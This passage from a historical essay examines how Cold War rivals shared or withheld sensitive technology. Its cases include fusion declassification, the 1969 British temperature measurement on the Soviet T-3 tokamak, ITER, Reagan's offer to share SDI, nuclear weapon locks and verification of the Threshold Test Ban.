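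A week later a member of Parliament asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard 1956). In September the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed opening basic research while, apparently, keeping reactor technology secret. According to minutes published by ICAAD, three commissioners voted to approach Britain about a common policy, and the chairman, Lewis Strauss, voted against. On 30 August 1958, Strauss joined the British in announcing that both countries would declassify all their work on controlled fusion.

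A United Nations conference on atomic energy opened in Geneva two days later. About 5,000 delegates attended, and scientists from eleven countries submitted 109 papers on fusion, 65 of them American and 14 Soviet. The United States shipped four fusion machines to Geneva. The scientists discovered that they had been trying similar designs in secret and had run into the same obstacles.

The governments could be this open because nobody was close to a working reactor. For years the gas in Soviet machines had stayed below about 350,000 degrees, while a reactor would need more than 100 million. Shafranov, who had joined the Soviet programme in 1952, describes the second half of the 1950s as a period of "profound pessimism". The Anglo-American announcement, printed in *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (The Press, 1958), warned that useful power might need "many years' sustained effort".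 An IAEA official wrote from Geneva that complete exchange of information seemed the only way to speed up progress.

The military reasons for secrecy had also weakened. By 1958 all three countries had tested hydrogen bombs and were making their plutonium and tritium in fission reactors, so fusion research no longer looked like a quick route to weapons when the rivals opened it.

They kept fusion research secret where it still mattered for bombs. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* lists controlled fusion under reactors and gives hydrogen bombs and inertial confinement fusion separate headings. Inertial confinement means crushing a small pellet of fuel very quickly, usually with lasers, and some of its physics is close to that of a bomb. The United States kept important parts of this work secret until December 1993 and still protects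 its hydrogen bomb designs.

### A British thermometer in Moscow

A dispute among physicists in 1968 and 1969 tested Drexler's claim about the shared language of mathematics and engineering. It concerned plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. Plasma would cool at once if it touched a wall, so researchers try to hold it in a magnetic field. In the Soviet design, the tokamak, coils produce a field that runs around a ring-shaped chamber. A current through the plasma adds a second field, which twists the field lines into spirals and helps keep the plasma in place.

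In most machines of the time, the plasma leaked out at about the rate given by a formula named after the physicist David Bohm:

*D* = *T* / 16*B*

*D* is how fast the plasma spreads across the magnetic field, in square metres per second. *T* is the plasma's temperature in electronvolts, each equal to about 11,600 degrees, and *B* is the field strength in teslas. Doubling the temperature doubles the leakage, so a practical reactor seemed out of reach if the formula held everywhere.

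In 1965 Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, reported that his tokamaks held plasma almost ten times longer than the formula allowed. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer did not think this proved the formula had failed. In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team announced far better results from the T-3 tokamak. The plasma had reached about 10 million degrees and lasted more than 10 milliseconds, ten times longer than in any other kind of machine.

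Many Western physicists did not believe the Soviet result. The Soviet team had worked out the temperature indirectly, from X-rays and from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and a small number of very fast electrons in a much cooler plasma could have given similar readings. Physicists also had reason to be wary because in January 1958 British researchers had reported a plasma of more than 3 million degrees in a machine called ZETA, a claim that newspapers celebrated but that turned out to be wrong.

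Artsimovich suggested to Bas Pease, the director of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, that British physicists come and measure the temperature themselves. Culham had been developing a suitable method, which Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, had described. It works as follows:

1. A laser sends a short pulse of light of a single colour through the plasma.
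2. Electrons scatter a tiny part of the light. An electron moving towards the detector makes the light slightly bluer, and one moving away makes it slightly redder.
3. Hotter electrons move faster, so they spread the light over a wider range of colours. The width of the spread gives the temperature.
4. The amount of scattered light gives the number of electrons.

If the detector is at right angles to the beam, the spread (one standard deviation) is

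*σ* = *λ* √(2*T* / 511,000)

where *λ* is the wavelength of the laser and 511,000 electronvolts is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass. For the red light of a ruby laser, at 694 nanometres, *σ* is about 14 nanometres at 100 electronvolts and 43 nanometres at 1,000. A few fast electrons could not imitate this result, because nearly all the scattered light would still come from the cool ones and its spread would be narrow.

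Four British scientists and a technician arrived in Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how they opened the tokamak's chamber to fit windows and mounted the laser on vibration-free benches. Their hosts grew impatient as technical problems accumulated. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 bursts of plasma, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature*, reports electron temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts and densities of 10 to 30 trillion electrons per cubic centimetre. The results agreed with those from earlier Soviet methods wherever the team could compare them directly.

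Western programmes changed course quickly. Princeton converted its main machine, a different design called a stellarator, into a tokamak within six months and soon matched the Soviet results. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and Japan also built tokamaks. By 1970, according to Shafranov and colleagues, several laboratories in America and Europe were ending other lines of research.

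This supports a more modest claim than Drexler's. Although the two sides already shared the equations and the definition of temperature, the Western physicists did not believe the Soviet numbers until people they trusted had checked them with their own instruments. But the shared physics let both sides agree beforehand on a measurement that would settle the question. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never found an equivalent measurement for counting troops in the MBFR talks.

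Artsimovich also wanted the inspectors to succeed. They could confirm his achievement while learning little of military value, although one of them guessed that a few unusually sophisticated pieces of equipment in the laboratory were military. A government with a secret weapon would be much less welcoming. The low stakes may also explain why the visit went ahead despite bad relations. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT and came in the same month as the Novosibirsk conference, but Culham had still assembled its team by December.

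### From a summit to a treaty

After the 1973 oil crisis, governments paid for a new generation of larger, more expensive tokamaks, at around $500 million each, and by the mid-1980s every major programme was planning an even bigger one. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed building one jointly at their Geneva summit in November 1985, where missile defence was much more contentious. After their next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan agreed to design the machine together. Design work began in Vienna in 1988 under the IAEA.

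The Reykjavik summit ended without an arms agreement, so in 1986 fusion was easier to agree on. Arms control then moved faster. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty the next year, and both countries had eliminated the missiles it banned before the detailed design of ITER began in 1992.

The partners had agreed easily on a design study because it left open who would pay for the machine and where it would stand. The detailed design took until 2001. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. The partners settled on the French site in June 2005, and Japan, which had wanted to host the machine, got a smaller tokamak as part of the deal. China, South Korea and India had joined by the end of that year. The members signed the treaty to build ITER in 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit.

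### Paying in parts

Europe pays for almost half of ITER, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they contribute mostly components, systems or buildings rather than money. Every member has access to all the scientific results and to the technology the project produces.

This arrangement is good domestic politics, as Drexler predicted for joint projects, because each government spends most of its contribution on its own industry. It also reduces worry about relative gains, since everyone receives the same results and each country gets practice building difficult parts. The disadvantage is that parts from many countries have to fit into one machine. Korean and European manufacturers, for example, have both made sections of the chamber that will hold the plasma.

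ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. The dates in the table come from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, and the costs come from that article and from Feore (2026), *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

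| Plan | Start of operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2016 | €5.9 billion |
| Revisions of 2010–12 | 2020 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 plan | 2025 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 plan | 2034 | €5 billion more |

ITER's planned start was ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006. The dates are not quite comparable, because the earlier plans began with a brief demonstration in an unfinished machine, while the 2024 plan begins with research in a more complete one. But the main experiments, which use deuterium and tritium, have also been delayed, from 2035 to 2039. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion.

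In his slides, Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, blames late deliveries, faulty parts, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Joint ownership probably made some of these worse, and an independent review in 2014 called for an overhaul of the management. It is hard to say how much, since no country has tried to build such a machine alone. The largest tokamaks of the 1980s, one of them a joint European project, each took about six years to build, but they were much smaller and their owners were allies.

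The work has gone better under the new plan. According to ITER (2025), the members noted in November 2025 that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and spending less than expected. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that engineers installed the seventh of nine sections of the machine's core in late November 2026. They expect to install the last two by mid-2027.

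### Rivals inside the project

Russia is still a member of ITER despite its invasion of Ukraine and the European sanctions that followed. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* explains that the project's rules do not allow members to expel another member. Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology for ITER, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). As on the space station, the partners depend on each other, so both sides would lose by ending the partnership.

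Senior representatives of the United States, China and Russia met again at the ITER Council in June 2026 (ITER, 2026). China takes part in ITER even though American law largely bars it from working with NASA. The difference is probably that a tokamak, unlike a space rocket, has very little military value for a country that already has nuclear weapons.

Commercial rivalry may now limit sharing more than military secrecy does. Investors have put €11.5 billion of venture capital into fusion companies, according to a European commissioner whom Feore quotes. When the European Commission published its plan for commercial fusion on 2 December 2026, the commissioner said, "We are here to win a global technology race."

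## Offers to share missile defences

On the second morning of the Reykjavik summit, 12 October 1986, President Reagan praised the officials who had made a breakthrough on nuclear fusion overnight, in an agreement that led to ITER. Later in the same meeting, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he reminded Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States had proposed a binding treaty to share research on defences against nuclear missiles. That offer led to nothing, but it was the closest the superpowers had come since 1946 to jointly developing a decisive weapon, since a working defence could have decided a nuclear war.

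### Why one side's shield threatens the other

Reagan announced the idea behind the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983, in his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*. The State Department described SDI, which critics called Star Wars, as a research programme to find out whether advanced technology could protect the United States from missiles, so that its safety would no longer rest on the threat of retaliation. Researchers studied lasers, satellites to track missiles, and small interceptors to ram them in space. According to Fischer, in *Nuclear Abolitionism, Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 INF Treaty*, some critics expected an arms race in space, while others considered the programme an expensive fantasy. The United States never deployed the system.

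A shield looks harmless, but it can make it safer for its owner to attack. Suppose that two countries have 5,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack with all 5,000 would destroy 90% of the victim's warheads before it could fire them. If fewer warheads get through, they destroy proportionately less. A shield can stop 500 warheads. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Warheads on each side | Who has a shield | Warheads that reach the victim | Warheads that reach the attacker in reply |
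|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Nobody | 5,000 | 500 |
| 5,000 | The attacker | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Both | 4,500 | 450 |
| 1,000 | Both | 500 | 50 |
| 500 | Both | 0 | 0 |

This shield would stop only a tenth of a full attack, so it would do little for a country that was struck first. But if the country with the shield struck first, the shield could stop all the missiles its victim had left to fire back. A Soviet planner would therefore have reason to see it as preparation for an American first strike. Reagan conceded in his speech that defences combined with offensive missiles could look aggressive.

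Giving both sides the shield restores most of the retaliation an attacker would face. But if the two countries then cut their missiles, as in the last two rows, they pass through a stage at which an attacker has less to fear than before, and they are safe only once the missiles are nearly gone. The order and timing of the cuts would therefore matter a great deal.

Drexler also worried that almost any space-based defence then under discussion, if it could destroy missiles, could also destroy an opponent's defences or stop the opponent from putting any into orbit. The first country to finish its system could then decide whether its opponent could have one.

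### From a presidential remark to Reykjavik

Within a week of the speech, Reagan was talking about giving the technology to the Soviet Union. On 28 April 1983 Richard Ullman, a professor of international affairs at Princeton, went further, proposing in The New York Times a joint defence programme with extensive sharing of technology. Drexler cites both in his notes, along with an article of March 1984 in which the head of a Pentagon study group called sharing a distant possibility.

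Ullman proposed full joint development, whereas Reagan promised to hand over defences that Americans would have built alone. This would leave the Soviet Union unprotected until the United States kept its promise.

George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, proposed a third version, joint control. In October 1985 he and a CIA colleague wrote a paper on the idea that left out the technology. According to a cover note quoted in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, they thought technical detail would confuse the reader, because they were making "a political proposal". In December Keyworth suggested to Reagan that the two governments jointly control defences in space.

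The White House then ordered a study of how sharing might work. The CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986), a set of internal memos from that May, shows the agency choosing its representatives. One official advised the director to send someone with enough political sense "to watch out for your interests".

Reagan gave his advisers his most concrete plan in June 1986. The State Department's *Editorial Note* prints his guidance, which starts from his belief that Soviet leaders sincerely feared an American first strike. Both countries would continue their research, and each would invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and they would then phase in the defences as they removed the missiles. Once tests watched by both sides had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it with the other side, and eventually with "all responsible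 nations".

Reagan's offer to share missile defences was a serious attempt to deal with the dangerous stage shown in the table. He made the offer in a letter to Gorbachev on 25 July and repeated it in person at Reykjavik.

### What Reagan offered and why Gorbachev refused

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first afternoon, Reagan offered to sign a treaty at once. It would commit the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He said the defence would protect people if a madman wanted to use such weapons, and named the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, as an example. He also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put atomic weapons under international control when it was the only country that had them. Gorbachev replied that he would like to turn to his next question.

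At the end of the meeting, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

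Gorbachev's argument was good, because a government that won't export dairy equipment for fear of what its rival might gain is unlikely to export a shield against nuclear attack. It was also unclear what Reagan was offering him. In his June guidance, Reagan had promised the system itself. On the Saturday in Reykjavik he offered its benefits, and on the Sunday he spoke of sharing research and said that the technology would not threaten anyone if it were available to everyone.

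Even a credible offer might not have tempted Gorbachev, because he did not want missile defences. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build a strategic defence and would respond to SDI in other ways. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) explains that his scientists had told him the defences would probably not work, and that if they did, extra warheads and decoys could defeat them cheaply. Joint development requires two governments that want the same product. Both had wanted a docking in orbit, and both wanted a fusion reactor, but Reagan wanted missile defences while Gorbachev wanted the technology kept in the laboratory.

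The Reykjavik summit ended without a deal because Gorbachev would agree to eliminate strategic weapons within ten years only if the United States confined SDI tests to laboratories, and Reagan refused. Reagan said they were losing a historic agreement over one word. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, since the Soviet Union would be destroying its missiles while the United States tested a defence in space. The offer to share missile defences had played so small a part in the negotiations that neither man raised it to save the deal. Neither mentions it in the Soviet record of the last session, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986).

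Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer. They think Reagan was sincere, and that the American government would have come under pressure to keep his promise, despite fierce opposition from its own military and foreign policy officials. But accepting would have been risky for the Soviet Union, which would have had to tolerate tests in space and begin giving up its missiles years before there was a system to share. A later president could also have broken the promise. As in 1946, one side had to make concessions early in return for something the other would provide at the end. During the overnight talks Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

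Drexler had expected that inviting the Soviet Union to take part would reassure it somewhat, even if it declined. There is little sign of this at Reykjavik. Gorbachev did soften his position within weeks. By 30 October he and his foreign minister were discussing whether and when to reveal that they would allow tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. But in the notes that Savranskaya and Blanton describe, he was worried that Washington was retreating from the summit's understandings, and nothing in them suggests that the offer to share had calmed him.

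### What officials in Washington thought

Gorbachev did not know that Reagan's own staff also had doubts. Three months before the summit, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, told Reagan in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that an interagency group had found serious deficiencies in Keyworth's idea of joint control. Depending on the details, the Soviet Union might secretly sabotage the system or learn enough from it to develop countermeasures.

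Poindexter's group also drew up criteria for judging other schemes. Any sharing had to protect American intelligence sources, not weaken alliances and be invulnerable to countermeasures. It also had to be "consistent with U.S. technology transfer policy". That policy kept drilling equipment from the Soviet Union, so the administration's criteria already included the restriction behind Gorbachev's objection.

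Ten days after Reykjavik, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) told American negotiators in Geneva that the proposal in the July letter was still open. Early in 1987 Reagan told his senior advisers about a new version, an international SDI that would shoot down any ballistic missile, whoever fired it. An international group would monitor the work.

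The notes of that discussion, in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, are not verbatim, but they clearly show doubts. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, warned against involving the United Nations and said that Europe still needed nuclear weapons to deter a war. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, expected the Soviet Union to pack the international group with members it could influence. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the idea would need a whole new order of negotiation. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, liked the moral position it would give the United States, but remarked that sharing had "always scared the pants off some". Reagan replied "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead.

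George Shultz, the secretary of state, reminded the meeting that the offer was to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology. He thought the clearest way for everyone to share the benefits was to eliminate ballistic missiles. On that reading, the Soviet Union would have received no equipment or designs, and the offer would have amounted to an arms control proposal.

Reagan thought that sharing would also help at home. He told the meeting that he would love to see Congress try to cut the money for an internationally shared defence. This resembles Drexler's claim that joint projects attract domestic support because they create work. But Reagan had in mind support for an American programme already under way, and the objections came from the people who would have had to share it.

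### Four levels of knowledge

Drexler thought that rivals could build a shield together without revealing much to each other. In his notes he separates four things a person can know about a device, each more or less independent of the ones after it. He uses a plastic box as his example, and the last column of the table applies them to a shield in space.

| Level | How an outsider learns it | The plastic box | A shield |
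|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What it cannot do | A quick look | It cannot fly or shoot bullets | It cannot hit cities or single satellites |
| 2. What it can do | A demonstration | It works as a cordless telephone | It can stop a mass launch |
| 3. What it is | Tracing the circuits | Its design and operating limits | Its sensors, interceptors and programs, and their limits |
| 4. How to make it | Not from inspecting the box | How to manufacture the parts | How to manufacture the parts |

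A person can know what a telephone looks like, how to use it and how it is wired without knowing how to make one. The most important fact about an active shield, that nobody can use it as a weapon, belongs to the first of these four levels of knowledge. Drexler therefore argued that partners would need to share mainly the first two levels, a limited amount of the third and none of the fourth. They could also divide the work so that no country learned enough to build a similar system alone.

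This is a good answer to the fear that a rival will copy the technology. It helps much less with the fear that a rival will defeat it, the main concern in Poindexter's and later Carlucci's memoranda, because a rival who knows what the system's sensors miss can evade it without knowing how to build it.

Some limits of a missile shield are safe to reveal. If an interceptor is too flimsy to survive re-entry into the atmosphere, an inspector can see that it could never strike a city, but learns little about how to evade it. Other limits are harder to verify. An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can probably also hit a satellite unless its programming prevents it. A shield could also be secretly programmed to spare its builder's missiles. A quick inspection can't rule out either possibility, because the harmless and dangerous versions are physically identical.

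*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which Frank Carlucci sent to Reagan in February 1987 after succeeding Poindexter, describes a possible arrangement for dealing with this problem. Interceptors and sensors in space would be under an international body, while each country would keep its own ground-based defences. The body would make sure that the system fired on every ballistic missile but ignored peaceful launches, and it could use test launches to check that nobody had rigged it. One advantage Carlucci saw was that the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack the system in a crisis if it believed that the system protected it as well.

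But for the control to be genuine, Soviet experts would probably need access to the computer programs and command arrangements. They could use these and the tests to work out how to beat the system. They might also learn how well American satellites detected launches, since the interceptors would depend on those satellites. Proving a fact at Drexler's first level therefore required opening up much of the third. Reagan approved further study, including a comparison with the Baruch Plan.

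Drexler's own safety feature, a shield that fires only on a mass launch, has a similar weakness. It would reassure a rival only if the rival knew roughly how many missiles would trigger it. If the threshold was 100, the rival would also know that 99 could get through. Revealing this may be tolerable, because 99 missiles could do terrible damage but could not disarm a superpower, and launching more in later waves would give the victim time to respond.

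A system can sometimes stay secure when an opponent knows its design. In good encryption, for example, the method is public and only the key is secret. A shield with enough cheap interceptors might also stay secure, but nobody knew how to build one. Drexler reports that the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz asked pairs of opposed experts which facts about missile defence they could agree on. They agreed that cost was the only known limit on the power of lasers and that the programming did not have to be free of errors. They also agreed that nobody had publicly presented a system that was both cost-effective and able to survive an attack.

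Drexler replied to such doubts that a shield did not have to be perfect. He argued that if both sides had one that stopped half of all missiles, it would be worth as much as a treaty that cut missiles by half. That is reasonable if the shield keeps stopping half. But an attacker who has studied the shield's software may get far more than half of its missiles through, while it cannot use missiles that inspectors have watched being destroyed. Drexler accepted that banning space weapons might be the best way to reduce the near-term danger.

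### Cooperation after the Cold War

Rivals have less to fear from showing each other a missile defence's weaknesses if the defence is meant to stop a third party's missiles. The American and Russian governments tried this approach after the Soviet Union broke up. In January 1992 President Yeltsin proposed a global defence that would draw on Russian technology, and in June he and President Bush agreed to develop the concept of a Global Protection System against limited attacks. Their officials discussed pooling warnings of launches, working together on technology and changing the treaties that restricted such defences. President Clinton's officials preferred to preserve the ABM Treaty and let the talks lapse in 1993.

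A smaller project from the same period, the Russian-American Observation Satellites (RAMOS), lasted longer. It was to be a pair of spacecraft that would view the same scene in infrared light from two angles. This could help both countries distinguish a rising missile from sunlight reflected off clouds. Such reflections had caused a false alarm in the Soviet warning system in 1983. The Pentagon tried to drop the satellites in 1999, but some members of Congress resisted. The Missile Defense Agency cancelled the project in 2004, before either satellite had flown. Rising costs and the lack of a final agreement between the governments seem to have contributed.

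The least demanding project was a joint centre for data on missile launches. In January 1995 Russian radar operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and in 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early warning data. Russia suspended its part in the preparations during the Kosovo war of 1999 but later returned. Russian and American officers successfully ran a temporary version of the centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared that computer faults might produce false alarms.

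In June 2000 Clinton and President Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The two sides argued over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would pay for accidents. Their growing quarrel over missile defence made a settlement less likely. Presidents Obama and Medvedev revived the plan in 2009, but that effort also failed.

The centre would have revealed almost nothing about how to build or defeat a weapon, so fear of technology transfer does not explain its failure. Taxes and liability were the sort of contractual questions Drexler overlooked when he wrote that engineers share a language. The governments could probably have settled them if the centre had mattered more. They had opened the temporary centre on time because it had a fixed deadline and addressed a danger both took seriously.

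A later dispute directly tested Drexler's first level. Around 2011 the United States was planning defences in Europe against Iranian missiles, and Russia feared that the interceptors could also stop Russian missiles. An interceptor's speed when its engine burns out would help show whether it could. American officials considered giving Russia such data, but members of Congress objected that it would help an enemy defeat the interceptors. Congress then restricted the sharing of classified missile defence information. Russia also wanted a legally binding guarantee, which the United States refused. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

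### The arms control result of the same years

The SDI talks allow a closer comparison than the docking agreement, because arms control and joint defence both involved the weapons on which each country's survival depended. Reagan and Gorbachev considered both in 1986 and 1987. Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. According to War on the Rocks, they also agreed on the basic formula for START that month.

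Arms control advanced because the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their disagreement over missile defence without settling it. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results* (1987) reported that Reagan thought his understanding with Gorbachev had resolved the disagreement and that the United States could deploy SDI when it was ready. Shultz said the same week that the Soviet Union had not promised to sign a treaty on long-range missiles without limits on SDI.

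The comparison is still somewhat unfair to joint development. The INF missiles already existed, and inspectors could count them and watch their destruction, whereas a shared shield depended on technology that the United States could not make work even for itself. But technical failure does not explain everything. Sharing met resistance in Washington well before anyone had a system to share, and the joint data centre needed little more than telephones, computers and a building.

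## Nuclear weapons laboratories working with their rivals

American and Soviet weapons scientists were measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites less than two years after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach a deal at Reykjavik. In the 1990s some of the same people worked together to protect Russian plutonium from theft. Weapons laboratories hold some of the most dangerous knowledge a country has, so this cooperation is closer to what Drexler had in mind than spaceflight or fusion research is. But the scientists cooperated on safety, security and measurement, and each side kept its weapon designs secret.

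### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it, including a thief or the commander of the unit guarding it. The United States developed these locks after members of Congress toured NATO bases in December 1960 and found American bombs, very lightly guarded, on allied aircraft. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, was among those who pressed for a lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe.

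An environmental sensing device protects against accidents by keeping the arming circuit disconnected until it senses conditions that occur only when the weapon is used. A missile warhead that falls off a lorry, for example, stays unarmed because it has not gone through strong acceleration followed by weightless flight.

A country has an obvious interest in its rival's weapons having both devices, since it is the likeliest target of an unauthorised launch. There are also reasons to hold back. Explaining a device may reveal something about the weapon around it, and a rival that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in which the United States had to choose:

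| Country | Years | Technology | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | Yes |
| China | 1990s | Modern locks | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Modern locks | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | Yes |

Ding argues that simple and complex devices need different kinds of sharing. The early locks were little more than combination locks wired into the arming circuit, and a competent weapons engineer who heard of the idea could work out the rest. American officials could therefore share the idea without handing over equipment or drawings. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962.

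Engineers bury modern locks and sensors deep inside the warhead and tie them into its circuits so that a thief cannot bypass them. Fitting them well takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with those who have it and cannot fully write down. An American adviser would have to spend time with the rival's engineers, and could hardly help without learning about their warhead or revealing something about American ones. The recipient also worries that a lock supplied by a rival might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Ding argues that rivals share complex devices only when their experts already trust each other.

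The Soviet case supports the first half of this argument well. The Berlin Wall was built and the Cuban missile crisis took place during those three years, so good relations cannot explain why the United States shared the idea. The second half is harder to test with one success and two refusals. American and Russian experts knew each other by 1994, but their governments were also on unusually good terms, and Russia already had an arsenal as advanced as America's. Any of these could have made sharing easier.

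The law was also a reason for refusing help. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the cooperation with both Russia and China. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Chinese specialists had already asked for help with locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when Agnew visited their test site. Agnew thought the United States should agree, but Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

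The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire the bomb, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested one before 1967. The legal objection to helping China was therefore weak. It was stronger in the case of Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power.

China may have obtained the locks despite the US refusal to help. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might have helped instead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of these locks to argue that the United States may want Chinese AI to be safer, provided that making it safer does not also make it more capable.

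### A test limit that stalled

The trust between American and Russian experts began with a dispute over an arms control treaty. On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the yield (energy released) of underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

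The limit was fairly lenient. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, the Americans raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary insisted. The treaty also gave both countries almost two years to finish their larger tests.

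The two governments observed the limit from 1976, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. In those 14 years the United States set off about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a ban on all tests. President Reagan wanted to continue testing, and his administration said it could not accept the treaty without better ways to verify it.

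### Measuring an explosion from another continent

Seismometers anywhere in the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The argument was about how accurately they could measure it. Seismologists average the size of the ground waves at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*, and then work out the yield in kilotons, *q*, from the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The United States had observed this effect in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

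Suppose *B* is 0.75 and the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Both numbers are invented, since the American values were secret. Without a correction, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 150 × 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 377 kilotons. With half the correction, it still looks like one of about 238 kilotons.

The American government made an error of this kind. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Between 1981 and 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed these accusations on a failure to allow properly for the different geology.

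Officials made the problem worse by misdescribing the random error. They said seismic methods were accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore actually be 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and was just as likely to measure 600 or more, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

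Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of waves. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to a factor of *K*, together they are accurate to a factor of

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives a factor of 1.5. Some of the seismic waves used in these methods were easier to measure from inside the Soviet Union, which in the 1970s seemed unlikely to admit foreign seismometers.

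*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, judged that the remote methods then in use, including seismology, were not accurate enough for effective verification. The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX at the test site. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the end of the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield.

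The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet test sites. But a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change the result by about 50 kilotons, and the position of the bomb inside its container also mattered. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate.

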